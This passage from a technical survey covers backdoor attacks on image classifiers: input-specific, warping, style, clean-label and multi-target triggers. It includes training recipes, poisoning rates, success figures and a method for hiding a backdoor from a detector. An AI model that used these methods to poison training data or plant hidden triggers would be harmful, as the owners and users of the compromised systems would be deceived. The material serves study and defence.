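B(x, t) denotes image x stamped with trigger t. The triggered input is T(x) = B(x, g(x)), where g(x) is the trigger made for x, while B(x, g(x′)) is image x stamped with the trigger made for a different image x′.

The attacker has to run the generator on every image, which took Nguyen and Tran two to three milliseconds each time. The attacker also needs the image in digital form. A sticker on a stop sign would not work, because the attacker would have to know the pixels of the photograph before the camera took it.

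### When a trigger cannot be reused

Nguyen and Tran call an attack input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean input. That condition is weak, since a function may return the same trigger for every image. Their stricter definition adds two requirements. For any two different images x and x′, where y is the true class of x:

- Diversity: ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ > ε, for some fixed ε > 0.
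- Non-reusability: F(B(x, g(x′))) = y.

The double bars measure distance, so the first requirement means that images far apart must have triggers far apart. The second means that the network must ignore a trigger made for another image and classify x correctly. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of test images for which it does so.

### Three training modes

The attacker controls the whole training process, as in the main BadNets scenario, and trains the generator and the classifier together. Take two training images, a car and a frog, and suppose that the target class is "airplane". Training uses them in three modes:

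| Mode | Image | Trigger | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | car | none | car |
| Clean | frog | none | frog |
| Attack | car | g(car) | airplane |
| Attack | frog | g(frog) | airplane |
| Cross-trigger | car | g(frog) | car |
| Cross-trigger | frog | g(car) | frog |

The first four rows are ordinary backdoor training. To get all six rows right, the network has to check whether a trigger belongs to the image underneath it. If it only detected that some trigger was present, it would get the last two rows wrong. Memorising individual triggers wouldn't work either, because g(car) appears once with the label "airplane" and once with the label "frog".

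Each time an image comes up in training, the program picks a mode at random. In the main experiments, the probabilities were 10% for the attack mode, 10% for the cross-trigger mode, and 80% for the clean mode. Training took about 600 passes through the data, so an average image went through the attack mode 60 times and the cross-trigger mode 60 times, each time with a randomly chosen partner.

The classification loss adds up the errors from the three modes. A second term, the diversity loss, applies to the generator:

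L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers are 5 units apart, the diversity loss is 2. If the triggers are only 0.1 units apart, the loss is 100, and it grows without limit as the triggers become identical. The total loss is the classification loss plus the diversity loss, with equal weight.

The generator consists of two networks, one for the mask and one for the pattern. Nguyen and Tran trained the mask network first, then froze it, which made joint training of the classifier and the pattern network more stable.

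### Results with a single target

All three tests used an all-to-one attack:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

Accuracy on clean images was about the same as for models without a backdoor. The attack success rates were measured on test images that neither network had seen, so the classifier had learned a general relation between images and triggers. An all-to-all version also worked, with slightly lower success rates.

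Swapped triggers reduce accuracy on every dataset. The largest drop is on CIFAR-10, where cross-trigger accuracy is 6.5 percentage points below clean accuracy. Even there, the network misclassified only 11.84% of images with swapped triggers, including those it would have got wrong anyway, so it wrongly assigned at most 11.84% to the target class.

The attacker can trade some of these quantities against each other. When Nguyen and Tran raised the probability of the cross-trigger mode from 2.5% to 50% on CIFAR-10, cross-trigger accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. Raising the probability of the attack mode increased the success rate, as expected, but also unexpectedly increased cross-trigger accuracy.

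### Why training fails without the diversity loss

Nguyen and Tran also trained versions of the CIFAR-10 model with parts of the method removed. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced the same pattern t₀ for every image. The attack mode then trained the network to classify the car stamped with t₀ as an airplane, while the cross-trigger mode trained it to classify the same picture as a car. The two modes were equally likely, so training favored neither label. Clean accuracy, attack success and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at about 10%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes.

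The contradiction explains the failure on stamped images but doesn't fully explain the failure on clean ones, which made up 80% of the training data and had consistent labels. A network could in principle have learned the clean images and failed only on the rest. Joint training of two networks may have become unstable, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

Removing the cross-trigger mode as well resolved the contradiction. The generator still produced a single pattern, but the model trained normally and behaved like a BadNets model.

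When only the cross-trigger mode was removed, the diversity loss still pushed the triggers apart, and clean accuracy and attack success were unchanged, but cross-trigger accuracy fell to about 10%. This is the accuracy to expect if the network labels every image carrying another image's trigger "airplane", because one in ten CIFAR-10 test images is an airplane. The triggers differed from image to image, but any of them worked on any image. A network can learn what a large family of patterns has in common, as it did with the random squares of Salem and colleagues. Making triggers non-reusable therefore requires both varied triggers and training on counterexamples, which are images that carry another image's trigger and keep their true label.

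### A hidden string in every image

The Input-Aware attack requires control over the training loss, which an attacker who only supplies data does not have. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li et al., 2021) showed that data poisoning is enough for triggers that vary with the image. Its attack, usually called ISSBA, requires no knowledge of the victim's network, loss or training schedule.

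ISSBA borrows from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The attacker chooses a short string s, such as the name of the target class, and trains two networks on clean images. An encoder E takes an image and the string and returns a nearly identical image that contains the string. A decoder reads the string back out. Four loss terms guide the training: three keep the encoded image close to the original and natural-looking, and the fourth penalises errors in the decoded string. The triggered input and its trigger are

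T(x) = E(x, s)

trigger = E(x, s) − x

The encoder hides the same string in every image but fits it to the image's content, so the added noise differs from one image to the next. The attacker encodes some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class, and hands over the dataset. When the victim trains a model on it as usual, the model learns to associate the hidden string with the target class. To use the backdoor, the attacker passes a new image through the same encoder, which takes 0.2 seconds.

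Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet classes and on photographs of 100 celebrities from MS-Celeb-1M. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on the celebrity photographs, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the success rate was still more than 95% on both. An encoder trained on the ImageNet pictures worked equally well for poisoning the celebrity photographs, and vice versa, so an attacker can train it once and reuse it. Even images of random noise, once encoded, activated the backdoor almost every time.

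Although the attack is called invisible, its largest change to a pixel on ImageNet was about 83 out of 255, compared with 23 for a faintly blended patch and 236 for the BadNets patch. Li and colleagues argue that the encoded pictures still look natural, while the blended patch is easy to see on a dark background. This is possible because the eye notices a regular shape on a plain surface more easily than larger changes that follow the texture of the picture.

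Li and colleagues also tested whether triggers could be reused, by adding the noise made for one test image to another. The attack succeeded 23.3% of the time on ImageNet but 98.1% of the time on the celebrity photographs, where it worked almost as often as with each image's own trigger. They suggest that faces are so similar that noise made for one works on another. ISSBA's poisoned data also contain no correctly labeled images with borrowed triggers, so training does not discourage the network from responding to them.

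### Bending the image

The next attack adds nothing to the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift the existing pixels slightly, on the theory that people are good at spotting foreign objects in a picture but poor at noticing small distortions. The trigger function is

T(x) = W(x, M)

where M, the warping field, holds a small displacement for every pixel, and W moves the pixels accordingly. To make M, the attacker places a coarse grid over the image, four by four points in the main experiments, and gives each point a random displacement. Smooth interpolation extends the displacements to all the pixels between the points, and a final step keeps the shifts from reaching beyond the edge of the image.

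The field M is fixed, but its effect on pixel values depends on the image. Displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, in which case W takes a weighted average of neighbouring pixels. If three neighbouring pixels have the values 100, 140 and 60, and the field shifts them by half a pixel, the first becomes (100 + 140) / 2 = 120 and the second becomes (140 + 60) / 2 = 100, so they change by +20 and −40. In a patch of even sky, where all three values are 100, the same shift changes nothing.

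Nguyen and Tran first trained WaNet models in the usual way, on clean and warped images. The success rate was high, but the networks had learned to detect small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp. To correct this, they added a third training mode, the noise mode, which resembles the cross-trigger mode. The program adds random displacements to the warping field M, warps the image with the result, and keeps the true label. The network then has to respond to the warp produced by M alone and ignore similar ones. They used the attack mode for 10% of the images and the noise mode for 20%. The attacker again controls the whole training process.

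The attack success rate was 99.86% on MNIST, 99.55% on CIFAR-10, 98.78% on GTSRB and 99.33% on CelebA. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images warped with a randomly altered field. Eight models, each with a different random field, gave nearly identical results, so the attacker doesn't need a lucky choice of M. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still activated the backdoor.

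In a test of WaNet's visibility, 40 people tried to tell 25 traffic signs from their 25 triggered copies after being told how the attack worked. They were wrong 28% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier types of trigger and the 50% expected from guessing. Some triggered signs were recognizable because a round border was no longer quite round or a straight edge had a slight curve.

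### Learning the smallest possible change

WaNet's designers chose the form of the trigger by hand. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, let the training process find it. Their trigger is additive noise from a generator g, with a strict limit on its size:

T(x) = x + g(x), where no value in g(x) exceeds ε

The classifier trains on the usual backdoor loss, with equal weight on clean and triggered images. The generator trains only on the triggered part of that loss, and the limit ε prevents it from reducing this loss through large, visible changes. As in Salem and colleagues' BaN, each network adapts to the other.

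Doan and colleagues found that continually updating both networks made training unstable, because every change in the generator altered the data the classifier was learning from. They therefore split training into two stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, the classifier trains on triggers from a frozen copy of the generator, and an updated copy replaces it after each pass. After that, only the classifier continues to train. This attacker needs full access to the model and its training.

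The attack's success rate rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, with clean accuracy equal to or slightly above WaNet's. The limit on the change to each pixel was ε = 0.005, which is a little more than one grey level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Doan and colleagues saw no significant difference in performance for limits between 0.001 and 0.1. On the same scale, however, a change of 0.001 is only a quarter of a grey level and would be lost when the attacker saved the picture with whole-number pixel values. The smallest limits may therefore work only if the attacker can feed unrounded values to the network.

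In a repeat of the WaNet test with 40 people and 50 traffic signs, 50.4% of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 60.8% of the triggered signs and 60.0% of the clean ones as genuine, so they could not tell them apart. In the original WaNet test, those figures were 38.6% and 82.6%.

### A style as the trigger

A trigger can also be easy to see without looking suspicious. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents DFST, an attack that makes an image look like a photograph taken in low sun.

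The generator comes from CycleGAN, a method for changing the style of images without matched pairs of examples. Cheng and colleagues collected 250 photographs with the sunset look and 10% of the training images from each class. CycleGAN trains one network to turn ordinary images into sunset images and a second to turn them back. Two more networks are trained to tell the results from real images. Training also requires that an image converted to the other style and back match the original, which keeps its content intact. The attacker uses the first network as T and keeps it secret.

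Simple poisoning with these images was not enough, for much the same reason as with WaNet. The network took a shortcut and learned that a purplish tint meant the target class, so that a plain colour filter could also activate the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues removed such shortcuts with a procedure they call controlled detoxification:

1. Train the network on clean and sunset images until the backdoor works.
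2. Compare the activations for clean images and their sunset versions, and pick out the neurons that react much more strongly to the sunset versions.
3. Train another small network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so that these neurons respond and the classifier outputs the target class. Its output reveals the shortcut, for example the tint.
4. Add the altered images to the training set with their true labels, retrain, and repeat until the feature injector no longer finds a simple feature.

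Step 4 again supplies counterexamples, but here the attacker has to work out in each round what they should be. The attacker needs the model, the data and control of the training. CycleGAN takes about five hours, poisoning up to an hour and a half, and detoxification between one and two and a half hours.

Cheng and colleagues attacked nine classifiers and measured the attack's success rate on 200 test images for each. After the initial poisoning, the success rate was between 97.8% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a ten-class part of ImageNet. On a set of faces, it was 85.2% for one network and 92.0% for another, and clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. In the six CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models, success rate and clean accuracy changed little during detoxification.

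The sunset look makes images much harder to classify, even for networks without a backdoor. These networks correctly classified 55% to 61% of the CIFAR-10 sunset images, compared with more than 91% of the originals. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of sunset pictures in the training data.

### Poisoned images with correct labels

All the attacks above change the labels of the poisoned images, so a person checking the data might notice a dog labelled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is harder, because the network can learn to classify these images from their content and ignore the trigger. *COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that makes the trigger effective by simulating the victim's training in advance.

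The attacker trains a generator g alternately with a surrogate classifier, a stand-in for the model that the victim will later train. In one step, the surrogate learns from a poisoned dataset, as the victim's model would. In the next, the generator adjusts its triggers so that they send more images to the target class in the surrogate. The trigger function is

T(x) = (x + η · Q(g(x))) ∗ k

Here η limits the strength of the noise, Q uses the discrete cosine transform to remove the noise's finest details, and k slightly blurs the whole picture. Q and k are included because earlier triggers left fine-grained traces that a detector could learn to recognise.

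Huynh and colleagues found that the generator tended to produce adversarial noise, which fools a network whether or not its training data was poisoned. Triggers from this version succeeded on 94.72% of images in a poisoned CIFAR-10 model and on 91.29% in one trained only on clean images, so the poisoning contributed almost nothing. They corrected this by adding a loss term that requires a separately trained clean classifier to still classify the triggered images correctly. The success rate was then 97.73% with poisoning and 6.60% without. The same comparison would be worth making for LIRA, whose generator also learns by fooling a classifier, although its noise is about eight times weaker.

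The attacker needs access only to the training data. With a noise limit of 10 out of 255 and a poisoning rate of 5%, COMBAT succeeded on 97.73% of images on CIFAR-10, 83.78% on ten ImageNet classes and 99.84% on CelebA. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. With only 25 poisoned images and a somewhat stronger trigger, the attack still succeeded on 72.31% of images.

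The victim's network may also differ from the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate stayed between 87% and 99% for three other architectures. On the ImageNet classes, it fell to 23.11% for a vision transformer, a type of network that needs more training data. Huynh and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset of 13,000 images. The same architecture reached 99.77% on the much larger CelebA.

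### Invisible, different for each input, or not reusable

Papers on these attacks use "dynamic", "input-aware" and "sample-specific" loosely, and the terms can refer to separate properties. A trigger is invisible if people cannot tell triggered images from clean ones, which matters to a person inspecting the data. It is input-specific if the change it makes depends on the image. It is not reusable if the version made for one image fails on another, which matters to a defender who tests a suspected trigger on clean images.

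| Attack | Invisible? | Different for each input? | Not reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | no | yes | yes: 88% to 97% accuracy with swapped triggers |
| ISSBA | natural-looking, but pixel changes are large | yes | partly on ImageNet, hardly at all on faces |
| WaNet | largely: 28% wrong answers | pixel changes differ, the warping field does not | no: one field works on every image |
| LIRA | yes: 50.4% wrong answers | yes | no evidence |
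| DFST | no, but natural-looking | pixel changes differ, the style does not | no evidence |
| COMBAT | weak noise and a slight blur | yes | no evidence |

None of the six has been shown to have all three properties. The Input-Aware attack has the best evidence of non-reusability, but its triggers are conspicuous, and Nguyen and Tran listed more natural ones as future work. LIRA, COMBAT and DFST have no training mode that penalises swapped triggers, so there is little reason to expect that a trigger computed for one input would fail on another. Huynh and colleagues describe an "input-aware" COMBAT as a separate variant, which suggests that they do not consider the basic version strictly input-aware.

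The formal definitions also differ. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if any two images have different triggers, whether or not one image's trigger would work on another. Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space attack as one where the difference between T(x) and x is not constant, and they count existing pixel-space attacks as instances of it. Even BadNets meets this definition, since a white patch changes a grey pixel less than a black one.

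*Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (2023) argues that Input-Aware triggers often work on images other than their own, and that ISSBA's generator does not transfer between models and tasks. Neither criticism fits the original results well. At least 88% of images given another image's Input-Aware trigger kept their correct label, and ISSBA's encoder transferred between two datasets with almost no loss in performance. ISSBA's real weakness is that its own triggers often work on other images.

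### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

The early designs remain the standard examples. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues still present the Input-Aware attack as the main case of a trigger computed for each image. They treat the type of trigger and whether it depends on the input as separate questions, which avoids some of the confusion described above.

In May 2026, Wang, Li and Wong presented a stronger attack in *DSA*. They asked what the best possible input-specific trigger would be if the victim trained an ideal classifier on the poisoned data, and concluded that triggered images should land in low-density regions, the parts of the input space where clean images are rare.

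Moving poisoned images into regions with few clean images improves both attack success and clean accuracy. Suppose a region contains 100 clean training images and the attacker adds 10 poisoned ones. The ideal classifier keeps the true label there because that label is right more often. If the region has one clean image instead, the classifier adopts the attacker's label and misclassifies only that clean image. Manoj and Blum similarly argue that a backdoor can use directions that the clean data leave empty, but here a generator moves each image into such a region.

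The attack had a success rate above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet. After defenders fine-tuned the models to erase the backdoor, its success rate was still 50 to 85 percentage points higher than that of the strongest rival attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that such defences use clean data, which provide little information about regions where clean data are rare.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for alternative triggers, patterns that activate a backdoor although the attacker never used them. In models attacked with BadNets, a blended image, WaNet and the Input-Aware method, alternative triggers still worked after current defences had been applied. Cross-trigger accuracy, the measure of non-reusability, covers only triggers from the attacker's own generator, so a high value does not rule out other patterns that activate the backdoor.

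## Attacks that reach many target classes

Most attacks that compute a trigger for each image make the model assign every triggered image to one class, which the attacker must choose before training. *SFIBA* gives the example of an intruder whose backdoor makes a company's face-recognition system identify him as an employee called Bob. If Bob leaves and the company deletes his data, the backdoor becomes useless. With a backdoor that reaches several classes, the intruder could switch to Alice without modifying the model again.

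### What each target rule lets the attacker choose

Target rules differ in how much choice they leave the attacker once the model is in use. Take a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ten classes are, in order, airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and a single photograph of a cat:

| Target rule | Requirement | What the attacker can turn the cat into |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, target "airplane" | F(T(x)) = airplane | an airplane |
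| All-to-all, next class | F(T(x)) = y + 1 | a deer |
| One trigger each for frog, ship and truck | F(Tₖ(x)) = tₖ | a frog, a ship or a truck |
| Arbitrary target | F(T(c, x)) = c for every class c | any of the nine other classes |

An all-to-all attack gives the attacker less freedom than its name suggests. The trigger can produce all ten outputs, but the input's true class determines which one. A picture of a cat is always classified as a deer, and an attacker who wants the output "truck" has to start with a picture of a ship. Someone who can submit any picture can work around this limit, but an intruder in front of a camera can't, because he can only present his own face. A source-specific attack such as TaCT gives even less control, since its trigger works only on inputs from certain true classes.

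A backdoor attack with a separate trigger for every class is an arbitrary-target attack, because the attacker can make the network predict any class by using that class's trigger. The difficulty is making hundreds of triggers distinct enough for one network to learn them all without losing accuracy on clean images.

### One trigger, with a target that depends on the true class

*BadNets* tested an all-to-all attack on digits, and Nguyen and Tran later applied the same rule to their Input-Aware attack. They changed only the label in the attack mode, from a fixed class to y + 1.

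| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success, all-to-all | Success, all-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.46% | 98.47% | 99.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 93.16% | 99.32% |
| GTSRB | 98.93% | 98.13% | 99.84% |

The clean accuracies are those of the all-to-all models. Triggers still worked poorly on other images, with cross-trigger accuracy between 89.4% and 94.3%.

Nguyen and Tran attribute the lower success rate to the changing target. Because the network still has to recognise the true class, its ordinary classification errors also make the attack fail, and on all three datasets the success rate is about one percentage point below clean accuracy. Blurring the CIFAR-10 images lowered clean accuracy to 68.37% and all-to-all success to 66.63%. With the same blur, the all-to-one success rate was still 99.61%, because that network only had to detect the trigger.

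Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*, also made models classify digit i as digit i + 1, using a 4 × 4 pixel square that could appear anywhere in the image. They call this a new class of attack, although *BadNets* had tested the same rule on the same digits. Their training method is new, and it hides the backdoor from a detector that uses only a model's outputs. The detector is a small classifier trained on the outputs of models with and without backdoors.

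The training has two stages. In the first, the attacked network learns to match the class probabilities of a network with no backdoor on clean images, and to assign the attacker's labels to stamped ones. In the second, the attacked network and the detector train against each other. The detector learns to tell the two networks apart by their outputs on random-noise images, and the attacked network adjusts its weights to prevent this.

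| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99.3% | – | – |
| Ordinary poisoning | 91.92% | 81.06% | 96.3% |
| Teacher only | 98.74% | 87.39% | 99.4% |
| Teacher, then detector | 90.21% | 96.82% | 0% |

The last model evades the detector completely, but its clean accuracy is nine percentage points below that of the honestly trained model. A customer who checks accuracy on a private validation set, as in the *BadNets* scenario, would probably reject a digit reader that gets one digit in ten wrong. Even the ordinary poisoned model did much worse than Gu and colleagues' digit reader, which lost almost no accuracy under the same rule. Their trigger was always in a dark corner, whereas a square at a random position can cover part of the digit.

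All-to-all attacks need more poisoned data even when the model has only one trigger. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, using a white 3 × 3-pixel square as the trigger on CIFAR-10. They divided the ten true classes into X groups and gave each group its own target. With 100 poisoned images (0.2% of the training set), the success rate was 87.8% for one target, 50.7% for five and 43.8% for ten.

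Earlier attackers had assigned targets at random or simply moved each class to the next one. Wang and colleagues chose the assignment to suit the network:

1. Train a stand-in model and average its inner activations over the images of each class, which gives each class a position.
2. Group classes whose positions are close, such as cats and dogs, so that the network has fewer fine distinctions to learn.
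3. Give each group a distant target. Sending cats and dogs to "truck" is easier than sending them to "bird", whose features overlap with theirs.

This raised the success rate by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10, 16.4% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 14.1% on TinyImageNet, and by up to 28% in individual cases. However, the attacker has less control over which target each class gets, because the distances between classes now determine it.

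### One patch for each target class

In *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, Harikumar, Rana and colleagues (2022) built the Multi-Target Trojan Attack to test a defence. Each target class has its own trigger, a 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 square of random coloured pixels. The square can appear anywhere in the image, both in training and in use, so an attacker with a sticker doesn't have to place it precisely.

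On CIFAR-10, Harikumar and colleagues made seven of the ten classes targets and put a patch on 10% of the images in each training batch. The attack succeeded on 100% of images with either patch size. Clean accuracy was 93.93% with the smaller patches and 94.39% with the larger ones, compared with 94.55% for a model without a backdoor. The attack also succeeded on 100% of images on GTSRB and at least 99.76% on MNIST. On a collection of faces from YouTube videos, which has many more classes, they found it hard to keep clean accuracy high with 70% of the classes as targets, so they reduced the share to 30%. The attack then succeeded on 96.73% of images with small patches and 99.79% with large ones.

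They prefer such patches to input-specific triggers for attacks in the physical world. A car's camera photographs the same sign many times from slightly different positions, so a trigger computed for one picture may not work on the next. But their tests used only digital images. When they shifted the images by a few rows of pixels, the attack succeeded slightly less often, while a *BadNets* patch failed almost completely if the shift pushed it partly out of the picture.

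### Marksman: a generator that takes the target as an input

In *Marksman Backdoor*, Khoa Doan, Yingjie Lao and Ping Li, three of LIRA's four developers, replaced the list of triggers with one generator for all classes. They describe it as the first attack that can send any input to any class, although Salem and colleagues' c-BaN had done this in 2020 with visible patches that did not depend on the image. Marksman's triggers are faint and depend on both the image and the target class.

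The generator g receives an image x and a target class c and returns noise for that combination:

T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), where no value in g(c, x) exceeds ε = 0.05

The network must satisfy F(x) = y for clean images and F(T(c, x)) = c for every class c and every image x. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels out of 255. That is ten times the limit in the main LIRA experiments, though Doan, Lao and Li still describe the triggered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals.

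The generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then expands it. It takes the image and a list of numbers that represents the target class, and training adjusts this list too. Because all classes share one generator, the attacker doesn't have to design a pattern for each, and what the generator learns about one target can help with others.

Classifier and generator have different losses:

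classifier: L(F(x), y) + α · L(F(T(c, x)), c)

generator: L(F(T(c, x)), c) − β · ‖g(c, x)‖

The generator's loss falls when the classifier outputs c and when the noise gets stronger overall. The second term spreads the noise across the whole image; without it, the generator might produce a small, sparse pattern. The limit ε keeps each pixel's change small. Doan, Lao and Li chose α = 0.8 and β = 1. They write that α = 1 leaves the classifier unpoisoned, which contradicts the formula and suggests that the experiments put the weight α on the clean term.

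Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The program draws a batch of clean images, and a batch of images to be triggered. Each image in the second batch gets a target class other than its true class, for example "truck" for a cat.
2. The generator makes the noise for each pair of image and target. The classifier's weights move towards the true labels on the clean batch and towards the chosen targets on the triggered one.
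3. A second copy of the generator learns from the same batch how to make more effective noise.
4. After each full pass through the data, the second copy replaces the first.

The delay in step 4 keeps training stable, as in LIRA. The attacker needs full control of training, which took 500 passes over each dataset except MNIST.

### Marksman against patches, reflections and warps

For comparison, Doan, Lao and Li extended three older attacks to many targets by giving each class its own trigger. The first attack used a different patch for each class, the second used a different reflection, like those in photos taken through a window, and the third used WaNet's warping with a different grid size and strength. The team tested each image with every wrong class as the target, or 199 attacks per image on TinyImageNet.

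| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | Success, 10% poisoned | Clean accuracy | Success, 50% poisoned | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 0.3% | 57.7% | 95.1% | 52.7% |
| Reflections | 13.7% | 57.5% | 84.3% | 42.9% |
| Warps | 37.6% | 56.2% | 99.9% | 54.8% |
| Marksman | 99.9% | 57.5% | 99.9% | 57.7% |

A clean model reached 57.9% accuracy. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the patch triggers did no better than chance. At 50% they worked, but clean accuracy fell by more than five percentage points, and by 15 with reflection triggers. Marksman reduced clean accuracy by less than half a point at either rate.

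TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, so a poisoning rate of 10% means 10,000 triggered images, or 50 for each of the 200 classes. From those 50, the network has to learn which class a patch stands for and how to tell that patch from 199 others. At a rate of 50%, each class gets 250. Marksman has the same number of triggered images per class in any one pass through the data, but its training draws new images and targets at each step, so over hundreds of passes each class appears with thousands of different triggered images. Unlike a fixed patch, its generator also adapts to what the classifier learns easily.

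The comparison probably makes patches look worse than they are. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of images poisoned, patches succeeded on only 48.7% of images in the Marksman experiments but on 100% in those of Harikumar and colleagues. Having seven targets instead of ten hardly explains a gap of 51 points. The design of the patches and the details of training must matter a good deal, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as much as their new method.

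Like the Input-Aware attack, Marksman needs the image in digital form. Doan, Lao and Li leave tests of physical attacks to future work, and write that these tests would show whether Marksman is a real or only a hypothetical threat.

### Does Marksman need the backdoor?

A generator that can make a network assign any image to any class may just be producing adversarial examples. If so, its noise would also fool networks that were never poisoned, and the poisoning would add little to the attack.

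Doan, Lao and Li tested whether a trained generator works on other classifiers. They froze it, used it to poison a training set, and trained a new network from scratch on that set. On CIFAR-10, a generator trained alongside a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, had a success rate of 100% on a new ResNet and 99.9% on a VGG network. From VGG to ResNet, the rate was 99.6%. On GTSRB, the rates were between 99.5% and 99.9%. So an attacker who can only poison the data can still use Marksman if he trains the generator beforehand on his own model. *SFIBA* claims that Marksman's triggers transfer poorly between networks with very different structures. The published test does not settle this, since ResNet and VGG are both convolutional.

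The Marksman paper conjectures that training its generator resembles learning to produce adversarial examples for the first classifier, and such examples often work on other networks too. This strengthens the objection that the triggers may work as ordinary adversarial examples rather than through a backdoor. The paper adds that a Marksman trigger is different in kind because it comes from a generator that only the attacker has, but an attacker could keep a generator of ordinary adversarial examples secret as well. The transfer test doesn't settle the question, because every network in it had trained on triggered images with false labels, so either a backdoor or ordinary adversarial examples could explain the high success rates.

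One can separate them by applying the triggers to a network that never saw poisoned data. *Marksman Backdoor* does not include this test in its main results, but its appendix mentions that the success rate on CIFAR-10 drops to 0 when the classifier is not poisoned. If the generator was still training against that classifier, this would be strong evidence that the attack's success comes entirely from the backdoor. Doan, Lao and Li do not say whether it was, and a rate of exactly 0 would be surprising, because the first version of Huynh and colleagues' COMBAT generator fooled even a clean model on most images with a slightly tighter limit on its noise.

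Other attacks have been tested with cleaner controls. Harikumar and colleagues gave triggered images to a CIFAR-10 model that had no backdoor and a clean accuracy of 94.55%. It classified 94.54% of images correctly with their own patches and 93.41% with Input-Aware triggers. Neither kind of trigger has much effect without a backdoor, even though Input-Aware triggers also come from a generator trained together with the classifier.

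The control closest to Marksman comes from *FFCBA* (2025), whose generator also takes an image and a target class. Yin, Chen and colleagues trained the generator against a clean ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, then applied its noise to other clean networks. The noise sent 29.72% of images to the chosen class on a VGG network and 27.28% on a DenseNet, where chance would be about 1%. After poisoning, the rates were above 99%. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the success, but the noise also has a substantial adversarial effect without it. That effect is presumably much stronger on the ResNet, which the generator was trained to fool.

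Marksman's triggers are probably a similar mixture of backdoor triggers and noise that would have fooled the network anyway, in unknown proportions. The proportions may not matter to the attacker, but they should matter to the defender, because removing the backdoor doesn't protect the network from the noise.

### Sharing features between thousands of classes

At 50 poisoned images per trigger, an attacker using unrelated triggers would need 50,000 poisoned images to target all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) targets them all with 2,000, or two per class.

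Their triggers for similar classes look similar. The attacker does not need the victim's network, only a public image model as a stand-in, and builds the triggers as follows:

1. Run 25 images of each class through the public model and record the inner activations.
2. Compress these activations to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes, and average them over each class.
3. Compare each of the 30 averages with the mean over all classes. Write 1 if the class is above the mean and 0 if it is below. The result is a code of 30 bits for each class.
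4. Draw the code as a grid of black and white squares and stamp it in the top left corner of the image, where it covers 3.8% of the area.

A shortened example with five numbers shows the effect. The figures are invented and give each class's distance from the overall mean:

```
wolf      0.9   -0.4    0.7    0.2   -0.6     code  1 0 1 1 0
husky     0.8   -0.3    0.6   -0.1   -0.5     code  1 0 1 0 0
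teapot   -0.7    0.5   -0.2   -0.9    0.3     code  0 1 0 0 1
```

The codes for "wolf" and "husky" differ in one square, so when the network trains on an image stamped with the wolf code and labelled "wolf", it also learns most of what it needs for "husky". With random patterns, an example for one class gives no information about any other.

For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a grid of randomly coloured squares in the same position. The results on ImageNet with 1,000 classes were:

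| Poisoned images | Share of training set | Per class | Shared codes | Random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 100% |

Clean accuracy was the same as for a model trained on clean data. Attack success with the shared codes is below 100% because 30 bits are too few to distinguish all 1,000 classes, and some similar classes have nearly the same code. A longer code would fix this but would require more poisoned images.

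The random grids work either perfectly or hardly at all. The network learns them only after about 70 of 90 training passes, when it starts to memorise individual images, so stopping early would keep it from learning them. The network learns the shared codes gradually, along with the normal task, so stopping early enough to prevent that attack would also reduce clean accuracy a lot. The perfect score with eight images per class is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% score for patches on TinyImageNet with 50 per class, and is further evidence that the patches in the Marksman comparison were weak.

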